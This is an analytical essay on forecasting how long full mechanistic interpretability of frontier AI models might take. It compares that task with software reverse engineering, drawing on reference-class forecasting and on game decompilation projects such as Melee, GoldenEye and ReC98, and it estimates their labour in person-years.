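# Software Reverse Engineering Projects as a Guide to How Long It Will Take to Understand Frontier AI Models

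## The forecasting question and its background

Reverse engineering means working out how an existing artifact functions without its design documents. People do it to engines and circuit boards, and programmers do it to software when they do not have the source code. Since about 2020, a group of AI researchers has described its work on neural networks as reverse engineering. A trained network can do things that nobody programmed into it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

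The forecasting question is how much labour it would take to completely reverse engineer a frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems of its day. Nobody has done this, but programmers have reverse engineered many games, viruses and old business systems, and for some of those projects we can find out roughly who worked on them and for how long. If a trained network is similar enough to a compiled program, that history gives a starting estimate. The natural unit is the person-year, which is one person working full time for a year. Calendar time also depends on how many people work at once. Forty person-years could mean four people working for a decade, or forty people working for a year if the work can be divided among that many.

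### Programs, compilers and binaries

Programmers write software as source code, text in a language such as C that other programmers can read. A processor cannot run that text. A compiler, which is itself a program, translates it into machine instructions, and the file of instructions is the binary. *Compiler Optimization in a Language you Can Understand* (2024) has an example about as small as they come, a function that doubles a whole number:

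```c
int times2(int n) {
  return n*2;
}
```

With light optimization the compiler turns this into two instructions. Here they are in assembly, a notation that gives each machine instruction a short name:

```
lea   eax, [rdi+rdi]
ret
```

Both `rdi` and `eax` are registers, small storage slots inside the processor. The number to be doubled arrives in `rdi`. The first instruction, `lea`, adds it to itself and puts the sum in `eax`, and `ret` returns to the part of the program that called the function. The `lea` instruction is meant to compute memory addresses, but *Addressing the adding situation* (Godbolt, 2025) explains that compilers also use it for addition because it can add two registers and put the result in a third.

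Even here, compiling loses information. The compiler has turned the multiplication into an addition and dropped any comments, and a finished binary usually omits the names `times2` and `n` too. With optimization off, a nearly identical function compiles to a much longer series of instructions, which copy the number to memory, load it back, shift its bits one place to the left (which doubles it), store the result and load that again. One source can therefore produce several binaries. Different sources can also compile to the same instruction, as Godbolt shows in another post, *You can't fool the optimiser* (2025). He compiles four very different routines for adding two numbers, including one that uses a loop and one that calls itself, and all four become a single `add` instruction. Someone working backwards from that instruction can write source code that does the same job, but can't tell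 which of the four routines the programmer wrote.

### Parameters, activations and layers

A neural network consists of small units, also called neurons. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and one more number called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. A common function leaves positive totals alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The function's output is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, which stay fixed once training ends, whereas the activations change with every input.

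*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) works through a network with two neurons, h1 and h2, between its two inputs and its output. The network outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. No single unit with a simple on-or-off output can do this.

```
h1 = max(0, 1·x1 + 1·x2 + 0)
h2 = max(0, 1·x1 + 1·x2 − 1)
y  = max(0, 1·h1 − 2·h2 + 0)
```

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output y |
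|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

This network is specified by nine parameters, which are not much more readable than a binary when listed as numbers, but a reader can work out what they do. The neuron h1 counts how many inputs are on, h2 responds only when both are on, and the output is the count, cancelled when both are on. This is a complete reverse engineering of the network because it assigns a role to every part and predicts the output for every input, and there are only four inputs to check. A language model has billions of parameters and accepts any text as input.

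Jurafsky and Martin chose these weights, but in real networks a training algorithm sets them by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the error on examples. As with the addition routines, different versions can produce the same outputs. For example, doubling the weights and bias that feed h1 and halving the weight that leads out of it doubles the activation of h1 but leaves every output of the network unchanged.

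### Where the comparison came from

Chris Olah, who led interpretability research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, coined the term mechanistic interpretability for the study of the computations inside a neural network, which aims to describe them in terms people understand. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term to a series of posts by OpenAI researchers between March 2020 and April 2021, and reports that Olah wanted it to distinguish the work from methods that highlight which pixels mattered to an image classifier. It credits the first explicit definition to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which studies transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. That paper compares the researcher's task to that of a programmer trying to "reverse engineer complicated binaries into human-readable source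 code". A workshop at a major machine learning conference was still using similar wording in 2024.

It stated an aim without estimating the work required. The networks that Elhage and colleagues took apart had at most two layers and no MLPs, one of the two standard components of a layer. GPT-3, a large language model of the time, had 96 layers with both components. The paper described full reverse engineering of realistic models as "a very long way" off.

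Olah (2023), in the February talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, came closer to judging how hard networks are to reverse engineer. Olah matched the parts of a program with the parts of a network, but noted that training goes straight from an objective to parameters, with nothing like the source code that comes between a program's goal and its binary. Olah complained that people tend to treat interpretability as either trivial or impossible, and suggested that it might be "very hard but not impossible". Olah guessed that any interesting real network is probably harder to reverse engineer than a very complicated program such as the Linux kernel.

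Olah's remark is thin evidence for a forecast. He also said that he did not know much about reverse engineering ordinary software, and he gave no figure for either task. He did, however, rank the network as the harder of the two. If he is right, the labour of recovering something like the kernel from its binary, with no prior knowledge of it, is a lower bound on the labour of understanding the network.

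In the talk, Olah also explained that he wanted a complete understanding for safety reasons. He would like to be able to say that a model will never deliberately do a certain thing in any situation it could meet. Understanding only some parts of the model would not justify that claim, because an exception may lie in a part nobody has examined, perhaps one that is very rarely active. Olah saw two obstacles. The first is size, about which he was fairly optimistic, partly because AI might automate some of the work. The second is superposition, which worried him far more. In superposition, a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons, so single neurons take part in several unrelated features. Records of software projects are informative mainly about size, the obstacle that worried Olah less.

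### Forecasting from a reference class

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US defence research agency, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky argued that planners who estimate a large job by adding up the time for each step tend to underestimate its time and cost. They called this error the planning fallacy. Planners make it because they attend to singular information, which concerns the case at hand, rather than distributional information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. Part of the reason is that a project can be delayed in many ways. A building finishes on schedule only if no delivery is late, no strike occurs and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. Kahneman and Tversky recommended asking how long such projects usually last instead of listing mishaps. Later writers call this the outside view, and they call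 the set of past cases a reference class.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells the standard illustration, which comes from Kahneman's own experience. Members of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel guessed that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. When asked how long comparable teams had taken from the same stage, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40 percent had given up and none of the rest had finished in less than seven years. The team carried on and finished after eight years.

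Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a three-step procedure. The forecaster chooses a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, establishes the distribution of outcomes in that class from credible data, and places the new project within that distribution. For British roads, the class held 172 completed projects, of which 80 percent had overrun their budgets by no more than 32 percent. A planner willing to accept a one-in-five risk of overrun therefore adds 32 percent to the initial estimate, raising it from £100 million to £132 million for a motorway, for example. The corresponding addition for rail is 57 percent. The new project need not be placed in the middle of the distribution, because the last step, according to the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), includes asking whether the project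 is more or less risky than those in the class.

Planners took this up because the older methods had kept failing. Flyvbjerg reports average cost overruns of 44.7 percent for rail, 33.8 percent for bridges and tunnels and 20.4 percent for roads, with no improvement over seventy years of data. If bad luck or crude models were to blame, errors would fall on both sides of zero and shrink as the models improved, but they do neither. The British transport department and treasury adopted the method in 2004. Flyvbjerg has a stake in it because he drew up the British figures with the consultancy Cowi, but the case against unaided estimates rests on the overruns. The British tables are less useful for software, because they add anywhere from 10 to 200 percent to estimates for IT projects, with no distribution behind that range.

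Two of Kahneman and Tversky's calculations matter when the evidence is weak. The first moves the best guess toward the average for similar cases. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its type average 4,000, and the correlation between such expectations and actual sales is about 0.6. The forecast should then be 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. The second calculation sets the range around the guess. If the correlation is ρ, the range for a single case should be √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for the whole class. With a correlation of 0.4, that factor is 0.92, so knowing something about the particular case narrows the range by only 8 percent. People usually give narrower ranges than this. When they give ranges that they are 98 percent sure of, the truth typically falls outside more than a quarter of the time.

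A frontier model may not belong to any reference class. Kahneman and Tversky conceded that some problems are "essentially unique", such as predicting the date of an effective cure for leukemia, and the first complete reverse engineering of a frontier model looks uncomfortably similar. They suggested partly getting around the problem by changing the quantity being forecast. The costs of two unlike development projects may be impossible to compare, while their overruns as percentages of budget compare quite well. Similarly, a forecaster could use labour per function or per thousand lines of code from past software projects instead of their total length, then ask what the equivalent unit in a network would be. The forecaster would still have to choose among rival classes, which Flyvbjerg admits is harder for unfamiliar technologies, and could not use any class to foresee an outcome beyond everything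 in it.

### What the forecast takes for granted

Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering an engine, a piece of software or a neural network as the same three activities: breaking it into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses. If they are right, software projects and network projects are at least the same sort of work. Estimating how long a network project will take from how long software projects took requires three further premises.

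- **Past effort can be measured.** *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls obtaining valid data on past projects the hardest part of the method, and that is in a field where budgets and accounts exist. A hobbyist who takes a game apart in the evenings may log no hours. Abandoned projects are harder still to count, and a class that held only the finished ones would have hidden the 40 percent of curriculum teams that gave up.

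- **A network contains something recoverable.** Somebody wrote the program behind an ordinary binary, so a readable version of it existed at least once, even if the exact text is beyond recovery. No such version of a trained network ever existed. The two-neuron example happens to have a short description in words, which is no guarantee that a model with billions of parameters has one of any manageable length. If it has none, the software record gives the price of a job that cannot be finished.

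- **Success can be checked.** A programmer who has reconstructed some source code can compile it and compare the result with the original binary, so every piece of the work gets a verdict and the project has a recognisable end. An explanation of a network has no compiler to go through, and trying every input stops being an option soon after the four rows of the table above. Without some substitute for that test, nobody could say on what date the work was complete, and a forecast of the date would have nothing to be right or wrong about.

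## What counts as having reverse engineered something

People say they have reverse engineered a program when they have got it running on a new machine, and also when they can explain every part of it. These can differ enormously in labour, so a forecast has to specify which one it is about. For software, it helps to keep five levels apart:

| Level | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Running copy | The artifact runs on hardware other than its own |
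| Behavioural rewrite | New code gives the same results as the original on a set of tests |
| Matching source | New source code, built with the original compiler, gives an identical binary |
| Documented source | The source has meaningful names and explains what its parts are for |
| Working understanding | A person can answer new questions about the artifact and predict what a change to it will do |

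Understanding roughly increases down the table, but a project can reach one level without reaching all those above it. Read Only Memo, a newsletter about playing old games on new machines, lists several games, including *Pikmin*, that fans have almost completely decompiled but nobody has yet turned into a playable port. Matching source code compiles to the console's binary, but getting the game to run on a PC takes further work on graphics and controls. Some programmers also only want to study the code.

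### Matching code that nobody can read

Here is an invented function of the sort that a matching project might produce early on:

```c
void func_8003A1C4(struct Unk *arg0, int arg1) {
  arg0->unk_1C -= arg1;
  if (arg0->unk_1C <= 0) {
    arg0->unk_20 = 3;
  }
}
```

Whoever wrote this has worked out that the function subtracts one number from another and, if the result is zero or less, sets a third number to 3. They don't yet know what any of the numbers are for. After more study of the game, the same function might look like this:

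```c
void damage_actor(struct Actor *actor, int amount) {
  actor->health -= amount;
  if (actor->health <= 0) {
    actor->state = STATE_DYING;
  }
}
```

Both versions compile to the same instructions because variable names don't affect the output. Comparing the result with the original binary therefore can't catch a wrong name. If the number is really a shield's strength, the second version is misleading but still matches perfectly. Matching decompilation is attractive because it has an exact test, but that test only checks the matching level.

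Someone with a working understanding of the game could also say what happens if another function passes in a negative amount. Health goes up, and nothing in this function stops it from exceeding the maximum. To know whether that is a bug or the way healing works, they would have to know the code that calls this function.

A programmer can produce an identical binary without understanding even the arithmetic. Many C compilers accept blocks of assembly inside a source file, so a programmer could paste in the original instructions and get a perfect match. The definition that Read Only Memo quotes from a decompilers' wiki rules this out by requiring source code written from scratch. Projects also differ in what they count as progress. Some give separate percentages for code they have decompiled and code they have linked, or joined with the rest into the finished program.

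### Ports without understanding

Static recompilation can produce a working port of a game whose inner workings nobody has studied. A recompiler translates the game's machine instructions into a language such as C, and an ordinary compiler then builds that code for a modern PC. An emulator instead imitates the old console while the game runs. Given the doubling function `times2`, a recompiler would write something like `eax = rdi + rdi;`. This is C, but it transcribes the assembly, with register names where a programmer would have used descriptive variable names. A programmer known as Wiseguy built N64 Recompiled so that people could port Nintendo 64 games without fully decompiling them.

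The mechanical translation can even be the more faithful one. Sonic Dreamcaster, who has worked on ports of *Star Fox 64* by both routes, says one advantage of recompilation is that it works even for undefined behaviour, meaning code whose result the C language leaves open. Such code may behave differently under a new compiler, but a recompiler reproduces what the original instructions did, even if nobody has noticed the quirk. Sonic Dreamcaster also says that the decompiled version allows full debugging and helps preservation.

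The people who make these ports need to understand a little about the game. A computer science student called Flaffy has written RecompOne, which translates PlayStation games into the language C#. Flaffy told Read Only Memo (2026) that without a decompilation, the recompiler produces functions without labels and sometimes translates assets, such as pictures, as if they were code. Someone also has to identify each function that came from the console's standard development library and redirect it to a modern replacement, though RecompOne can do this automatically from the function names if a decompilation exists. So the person making the port needs to understand the parts of the game that interact with the console, but not most of the rest.

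That may be enough until somebody wants to change the port. Read Only Memo reports warnings from skilled programmers that ports written largely by AI agents will probably be impossible to maintain. Its author has several other objections to AI, and these predictions are weaker evidence than a record of failed maintenance. Still, maintenance is a good test of working understanding, because it largely consists of predicting what changes to the code will do.

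Anyone who has a neural network's parameters can make a working copy by copying the file to another computer. Apart from small rounding differences between chips, the copy will behave like the original on every test. The file is identical to the original, but it is not a matching source, because nobody has written any source code. Training a second model to imitate the first gives a behavioural rewrite at best. The imitation may agree with the original on the inputs that somebody compared, but it could differ on others, and its parameters are just as hard to read. The time programmers spend getting old games to run is therefore a poor guide to how long it will take to understand models, which already run.

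### What full understanding of a network might mean

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post. Gao concedes that the field has no watertight definition of full understanding (the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, has since proposed a numerical one) and that the goal may be impossible. Gao doesn't think the missing definition is holding the field back, because every existing technique still scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can think up.

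The post describes circuits, sets of connected components that produce a single behaviour, which a person can often fully understand with a day's work. But these circuits come from models that Gao's team trained to be easier to interpret, and understanding one circuit is not the same as understanding all of an ordinary model. A commenter under the post doubted that anyone could say what that fuller understanding would mean without describing something impossible.

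The commenter started with a strict standard, under which a single person must be able to answer any question about the model without simply delegating to another system. An engineer who uses a tool to search code and reads the results would presumably meet it, but someone who repeats an AI's answers without being able to judge them would not. The commenter thought no one could meet this standard because the world is very detailed, AI systems absorb much of that detail, and no person can hold it all.

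One could relax the standard and let the person take as long as they like over each question, looking up only the relevant details. The commenter thought this would fail too, for a reason that can be set out in steps:

1. To be certain of an answer about a model, a person must rule out any hidden structure that would make the answer wrong.
2. Such structure could be anywhere in the model.
3. So the person must take account of the whole model to answer even one question with certainty.
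4. No person can contain the whole model.
5. So no person can answer even one question with certainty.

This argument works only if taking account of the whole model means holding it all in mind. Someone who wants to know that no book in a library mentions a certain name has to check every book, but needn't remember any of them. A hundred people could also split the job and combine their answers. But parts of a model may matter only in combination. If any of *n* parts could interact with any other, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to check, which is 499,500 for a thousand parts and about 500 billion for a million. Groups of three or more would add to that. Whether a team could do the work depends on how many of those combinations it can safely ignore.

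The commenter considered lowering the standard once more, to accept answers supported by good heuristic arguments but not proved. Such answers might still be much more reliable than those from less ambitious methods. The commenter had once been more hopeful about this approach, but cited two phenomena that make it hard in practice. The first is self-repair. When researchers switch off a component of a language model, later components may change their behaviour and partly make up for the loss. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda found this across several families and sizes of model when they switched off individual attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. The compensation was imperfect and varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes it more than made up for the loss. A researcher who switches off a head and sees little change therefore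 can't conclude that the head was doing little. The second phenomenon is negative heads, which reduce the model's preference for the answer that other heads favour, so finding the heads that support an answer is not enough to explain why the model gives it.

Both cases illustrate a general limitation described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field. Researchers may correctly identify a computation that retrieves facts about Paris, for example, without knowing whether it is enough to produce the behaviour on its own or is only one of several mechanisms that produce it together.

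The commenter also asked why anyone who had retreated this far would still call the work ambitious. Google DeepMind's interpretability team openly dropped complete reverse engineering as its goal in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, also from December 2025. It now favours tasks such as predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour, which amounts to working understanding of one chosen question. The commenter liked most of the research Gao was defending, and objected mainly to setting a goal that is probably impossible.

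### Whether anyone understands an operating system

It would be odd to say that nobody understands Linux, even though no single person holds all of it in mind. In *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, Daniel Filan proposed that understanding AI systems could be a way to filter out dangerous ones. A critic commenting on the post in 2020 doubted that anyone knew how a laptop loads a website, down to the individual logic gates. Filan replied that no one person has to. He said different people can understand different subsystems, as long as their understanding is nearly complete and includes how the subsystems combine, and they can treat the rest as a small rate of random error.

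The commenter's argument applies to operating systems if certainty is the standard. To be certain that a kernel (the core of an operating system) will never send a private file over the network, an engineer would have to rule out code anywhere in it that might do so. The parts of a kernel like Linux's share memory, so a faulty printer driver can in principle overwrite an unrelated part's data. Experts keep finding security flaws in code that other experts have read for years. By this standard nobody understands Linux, which suggests that the standard is stricter than what people normally mean when they say engineers understand a system.

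But an operating system is easier to divide up than a network. Its functions mostly affect one another through calls and shared data, and an engineer can search the source for the places that use a given variable. This lets a team ignore most possible interactions without checking each one, although a stray memory write can still cause one that the team ignored. Programmers divided the system this way so that they could work on the parts separately. Nobody did the same for a trained network, which Filan's critic compared to a laptop that falls out of the sky before anybody has built one. Self-repair is some evidence that a network's parts depend on one another in ways that are hard to predict.

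A system's size alone may also prevent a team from understanding it. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that it may be intractable to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, responds to this kind of pessimism in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He points out that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, whereas biologists study systems that nobody built and seem undaunted. The point about closed systems is good, because researchers can rerun a network as often as they like and inspect every number in it. The comparison with biology is less reassuring, because biologists have not fully explained any animal, and their persistence doesn't show that they ever will.

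Neither side has shown whether a manageable explanation exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), conjecture that people can understand the algorithms inside networks, and accept that mechanistic interpretability is intractable if the conjecture is false.

Another reader of Gao's post, a mathematician, asked whether researchers might end up with a patchwork of explanations, each of which holds only for a small region of possible inputs. Engineers also understand an operating system in pieces, but those are pieces of code, so an engineer can list all the files and see which ones nobody has read. Researchers would still have to show that their explanations together cover every possible input. For a model that accepts any text, that might be as hard as finding a single explanation that always holds.

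### The level that the forecast needs

Static recompilation produces a running copy. Game decompilation projects mostly aim for matching source, and add names and documentation to varying degrees. Malware analysts usually want a working understanding of the parts that affect their decision, such as how a virus spreads, and seldom need source code for the whole program. People replacing an old business system need at least a behavioural rewrite, and usually some documentation of the rules the old system follows.

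The forecast needs to estimate how long it will take to reach a working understanding of a whole frontier model. It seems reasonable to let that understanding be spread across a team and to accept a small rate of error, since nobody understands a large operating system better than that. A narrower standard would not give the assurance Olah wanted about what a model will never do, and even this one would give it only with high confidence. Records of ordinary software projects can't show how long certainty would take, because those projects don't achieve it.

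None of these kinds of project routinely produces a working understanding of a whole artifact. The hours spent on a matching decompilation leave out much of the naming and explaining, so they may understate the work needed to understand a program of the same size. But they also include time spent getting a compiler to produce exactly the right instructions, which may teach the programmer little about the game. A forecaster who starts from those hours will have to adjust for both, and cannot treat them as a lower bound.

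## Game decompilation: how it is done and how long it took

Fans have written source code for many old console games, mostly for the Nintendo 64 and its successor, the GameCube. They work one function at a time, aiming for code that compiles to the same machine code as the original. Because they can check each function this way, they can report progress as a percentage and give the date they finished. Their records cover dates much better than the amount of work involved.

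### Matching one function

A programmer starts by running the binary through a disassembler, which lists its machine instructions in assembly. Suppose one function in an invented game looks like this:

```
sub   edi, esi
lea   eax, [rdi+rdx]
ret
```

Its three inputs arrive in the registers `edi`, `esi` and `edx`, which are the lower halves of `rdi`, `rsi` and `rdx`. The function subtracts the second input from the first, adds the third and returns the sum. To find out what the numbers mean, the programmer looks at the code that calls the function. Say that one caller passes in the points a player has earned, a penalty for slowness and a bonus, then puts the result on the screen. That is enough for a first attempt in C:

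```c
int final_score(int score, int penalty, int bonus) {
  return score + (bonus - penalty);
}
```

The arithmetic is correct, and no player could tell the difference. But the game's original compiler might turn this version into slightly different instructions:

```
sub   edx, esi
lea   eax, [rdi+rdx]
ret
```

The brackets make the program subtract the penalty from the bonus instead of from the score. The programmer changes the line to `return score - penalty + bonus;`, compiles again, and gets the original three instructions. Godbolt's four addition routines all compiled to the same single instruction, but compilers don't remove every difference between equivalent pieces of source code, and old compilers remove fewer.

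Real functions are often far longer, so programmers use tools for the first draft. Volunteers share attempts at single functions on the website decomp.me, which can run a program called m2c to translate assembly into rough C. decomp.me's *Frequently Asked Questions* warn that this draft usually needs manual work before it matches. The guide for newcomers to the Super Smash Bros. Melee project, doldecomp's *Getting Started*, has an example of a line from such a draft:

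```c
temp_r31 = arg0->unk2C;
```

This fetches the value stored 44 bytes (2C in hexadecimal) after the start of `arg0`. A programmer can guess from the file containing the function that `arg0` is a game object and that the value points to a fighter, so the line becomes `Fighter* fp = GET_FIGHTER(gobj);`. A cruder version that just reads the memory address would match equally well, but working out the types helps with later functions that use the same data.

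To do all this, the programmer needs the right compiler. In *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, Lewis infers from patterns in the instructions that the makers of Snowboard Kids 2 probably used a version of GCC from the 1990s. Finding the version and settings was mostly guesswork, but programmers can rule out most compilers by a game's age and look to similar games for settings to try.

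The last differences in a function often concern registers. A compiler picks registers by rules of thumb, and a small change to the source can alter its choice. In at least one old compiler, even a variable's name can matter, though names normally don't affect the output. Programmers can use a permuter, which makes small random changes to the source, such as reordering statements, and keeps those that bring the compiled result closer to the original. Lewis finds it useful when a function almost matches. If it is used earlier, it tends to produce strange code that scores well but that no developer would have written, which is a poor basis for the functions that follow.

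### Projects with known dates

| Project | Start | Finish | Size | People | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenEye 007 | November 2016 | August 2026 | 208 files | Led by one person | None reported |
| Super Smash Bros. Melee | July 2020 | September 2026 | Not reported | Volunteer team | Yes, share unknown |
| Zelda: Twilight Princess | 2020 | December 2025 | Not reported | Volunteer team | None reported |
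| Zelda: Majora's Mask | March 2021 | December 2024 | Not reported | Volunteer team | None reported |
| First Touhou game (ReC98) | 2014 | August 2022 | About 67,700 instructions | One main developer | None reported |

The table has no column for hours because volunteers rarely log them. ReC98, a project to reconstruct five Japanese shooting games from the 1990s, comes closest to having such a record because its developer sells the work in fixed units.

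Ernicke's *Mission erfüllt* gives the dates of the decompilation of GoldenEye 007, a 1997 shooter. The finished source code can rebuild the American, Japanese and European versions. Ernicke doesn't mention AI, but many people decompiling games were using it by the summer of 2026, so "none reported" is weaker evidence that the project didn't use AI than it would be for one that finished in 2022.

The Majora's Mask team had already decompiled another Zelda game, Ocarina of Time. Majora's Mask still took them more than three and a half years, and according to Nintendo Life (2024), they had yet to finish the regional versions and documentation. *How Twilight Princess Got Decompiled*, from the fan site duskport, dates the last match in that game's GameCube versions to 23 December 2025.

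For some other well-known games, we know roughly how many people worked on the decompilation but not how much work they did. According to *Zelda 64 Ocarina of Time Has Been Fully Decompiled*, a forum thread, dozens of people worked on Ocarina of Time. Video Games Chronicle's *Paper Mario has been fully decompiled* credits a single coder, Ryan Dwyer, with decompiling two versions of the shooter Perfect Dark. If one person can do what took dozens elsewhere, either most of the dozens contributed very little or Dwyer contributed an enormous amount. Programmers have also reconstructed Super Mario 64 and the PC game Diablo.

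Melee's online repository was created on 30 June 2020, according to ecosyste.ms, and Android Authority's *Forget emulation* (2026) reported the decompilation complete on 8 September 2026. By late December 2025, after five and a half years, the team had matched 47.5 percent of the code. It reached 64.46 percent by about April 2026 and finished the rest by September. The average rate rose from 0.7 percentage points a month before late December to more than 6 afterwards.

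The Russian games site PlayGround.ru reports in the headline of *Исходный код культового файтинга Super Smash Bros. Melee полностью декомпилировали* that AI helped. At the earlier average rate, the team would have finished around the start of 2032, after more than eleven years instead of six. People working without AI might have finished sooner than that. Luke Street, who ran the progress tracker decomp.dev, wrote that better tools and shared knowledge had already begun to speed up such projects, in a statement reproduced in *The Community Aspect of Decompilation Has Been Broken* (Moyse, 2026). Still, a forecaster can't use the actual finishing date to estimate how much human labour Melee would have taken without AI.

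### Why calendar time is not labour

Decompiling GoldenEye's 208 files took 117 months, a rate of fewer than two files a month. A full-time programmer would presumably go faster, so that time probably includes long stretches when nobody did much.

ReC98's pace depended partly on factors unrelated to how hard the code was. For years its developer had another job and capped orders at what they could healthily finish in four weeks, a limit that changed with their spare time. Backers also chose what the developer worked on. After the first game was complete, backers paid to have a related game ported to other systems, and at one point the developer noted that three months had passed without any reverse engineering.

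Team projects are even harder to convert into hours of work. Nobody has published the average number of active contributors to Melee or their weekly hours, so suppose 5 to 20 people each worked 5 to 10 hours a week for 50 weeks a year. Over the five and a half years to December 2025, that makes 6,900 to 55,000 hours, or 4 to 31 person-years at 1,800 hours a year, for slightly less than half the game. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes Street as saying that a moderately sized game used to take years "with a number of active contributors". This is the judgement of an expert who watched dozens of these projects, but it doesn't include the number of contributors or their hours.

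Adding people shortens the matching. The Melee guide tells newcomers to pick a short function, check that nobody else is working on it, and start. They can match it without reading most of the game. Documentation seems harder to share. ReC98's *FAQ* discourages outside contributions to the reverse engineering, because reviewing someone else's changes would take the developer almost as long as doing the work alone. The developer also admits to a financial reason, since they would like ReC98 to become their only job.

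### A range for one game

ReC98 divides its work into "pushes", which backers pay for in advance. The developer finished the first Touhou game, The Highly Responsive to Prayers, with push number 216, and ReC98 (2022) announced this on the game's 25th anniversary. The push number and the instruction count are enough to make an estimate, though each step needs an assumption.

An early progress table from ReC98 lists 60,796 instructions still to do in the first game, with 10.19 percent complete. The original total was therefore 60,796 / (1 − 0.1019), or about 67,700 instructions, not counting library code. The same calculation for all five games gives about 222,000.

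The first game took fewer than the 216 funded pushes, because some went to the other four games and to the project's website. It seems reasonable to assume that at least half went to the first game. The length of a push is less certain. ReC98 (2019) lists a development time of "12/12", without a unit, for a delivery of two website pushes. This could mean twelve hours in total, which is six hours per push, or twelve hours for each push. The repository dates from 2014, several years before regular funding. The unpaid work on the first game in those years might have been almost nothing, or as much as the funded work.

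| Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes spent on the first game | 108 | 216 |
| Hours per push | 6 | 12 |
| Earlier unpaid hours | 0 | 2,592 |
| Total hours | 648 | 5,184 |
| Person-years of 1,800 hours | 0.4 | 2.9 |

A later delivery allows a rough check on the number of pushes. In three pushes, the developer covered 1.25 percent of the code in all five games, or about 2,800 instructions. According to ReC98, this was roughly three times the usual speed because three games shared the code. The usual speed would then be about 310 instructions per push, so the first game would need around 220 pushes. This supports the high end of the first row.

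ReC98's prices suggest that a push took fewer than twelve hours. A push cost €30 from 2019 and €60 from December 2021, and the developer describes the arrangement as selling progress for an hourly wage. Twelve hours for €60 would be €5 an hour, which is very low for a programmer, though the developer says they had undersold their work in 2018. Even at €60 each, all 216 pushes would have brought in only about €13,000. A company paying market wages for the same hours would have spent several times that, so ReC98's prices are a poor guide to what reverse engineering costs.

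The estimate implies a rate of 13 to 104 instructions an hour. If the other games were equally difficult per instruction, all five would take 1.2 to 9.4 person-years. Shared code should make the later ones somewhat faster to decompile.

These hours include quality control and documentation, which ReC98 (2021) reported had "far surpassed the raw reverse-engineering work" by December 2021. If so, matching the code alone might have taken less than half the time. A forecast of how long understanding will take needs the total that includes this work, and most game projects don't provide it. Lewis says that in Snowboard Kids 2, many functions still have machine-generated names even when 100 percent of the code matches.

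The FAQ gives an example of what the extra work reveals. A mechanical translation of one piece of code shows, as the assembly does, that the game sets a number to 40 and later compares it with 32, but it doesn't show what the number is for. By studying how the game uses it, the developer worked out that the number counts down the frames (single screen updates) after something hits the player. The player can cancel the hit with a bomb only while the count is above 32, which leaves eight frames to do so.

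### What sets the pace

The source for much of a binary's code may already be available. Game developers use libraries of routines written by others, which the linker copies into the finished program. ReC98's developer found the source of two libraries that all five Touhou games use. In the fifth game, these libraries make up 74 percent of the code in the menu program and 40 percent in the main program. Nobody had to reverse engineer that code again, so the work can be much smaller than a program's total size suggests.

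Related versions of the same program also help. The Ocarina of Time team worked mainly from a debug version of the game, which contains commands for testing it. Some binaries also come with debug symbols, which record the original names of functions and variables and can supply part of the documentation. For the fifth Touhou game, ReC98's developer had the source code of uth05win, an earlier fan-made Windows version. It helped a lot early on, but it contained errors and deliberate changes, so the developer still had to check its code against the original game's binary.

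Experience with a compiler helps programmers match later functions, and even functions in other games. ReC98's developer eventually understood the Borland compiler used for these games so well that matching became mostly mechanical. The first functions in a project take longer than later ones because the programmers are also learning the compiler and building tools.

Programmers tend to leave the hardest functions for last. In Super Mario 64 DS, members of tangOS decomps, a group that hosts decompilation projects, have matched about 98 percent of the functions but only 91 percent of the code by size, so the remaining functions must average almost five times the length of the matched ones. Counting functions can therefore overstate a project's progress. The original Super Smash Bros. for the Nintendo 64 stood at 96.62 percent in Retro Dodo's report from about April 2026, and Android Authority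 reported it finished in August. The last 3.4 percent took around four months, and Melee gained most of its remaining 36 percent in the same period.

### Projects that have not finished

The table above includes only completed projects, since each has a finishing date. If difficult projects are more likely to stall, this sample is biased toward easier ones.

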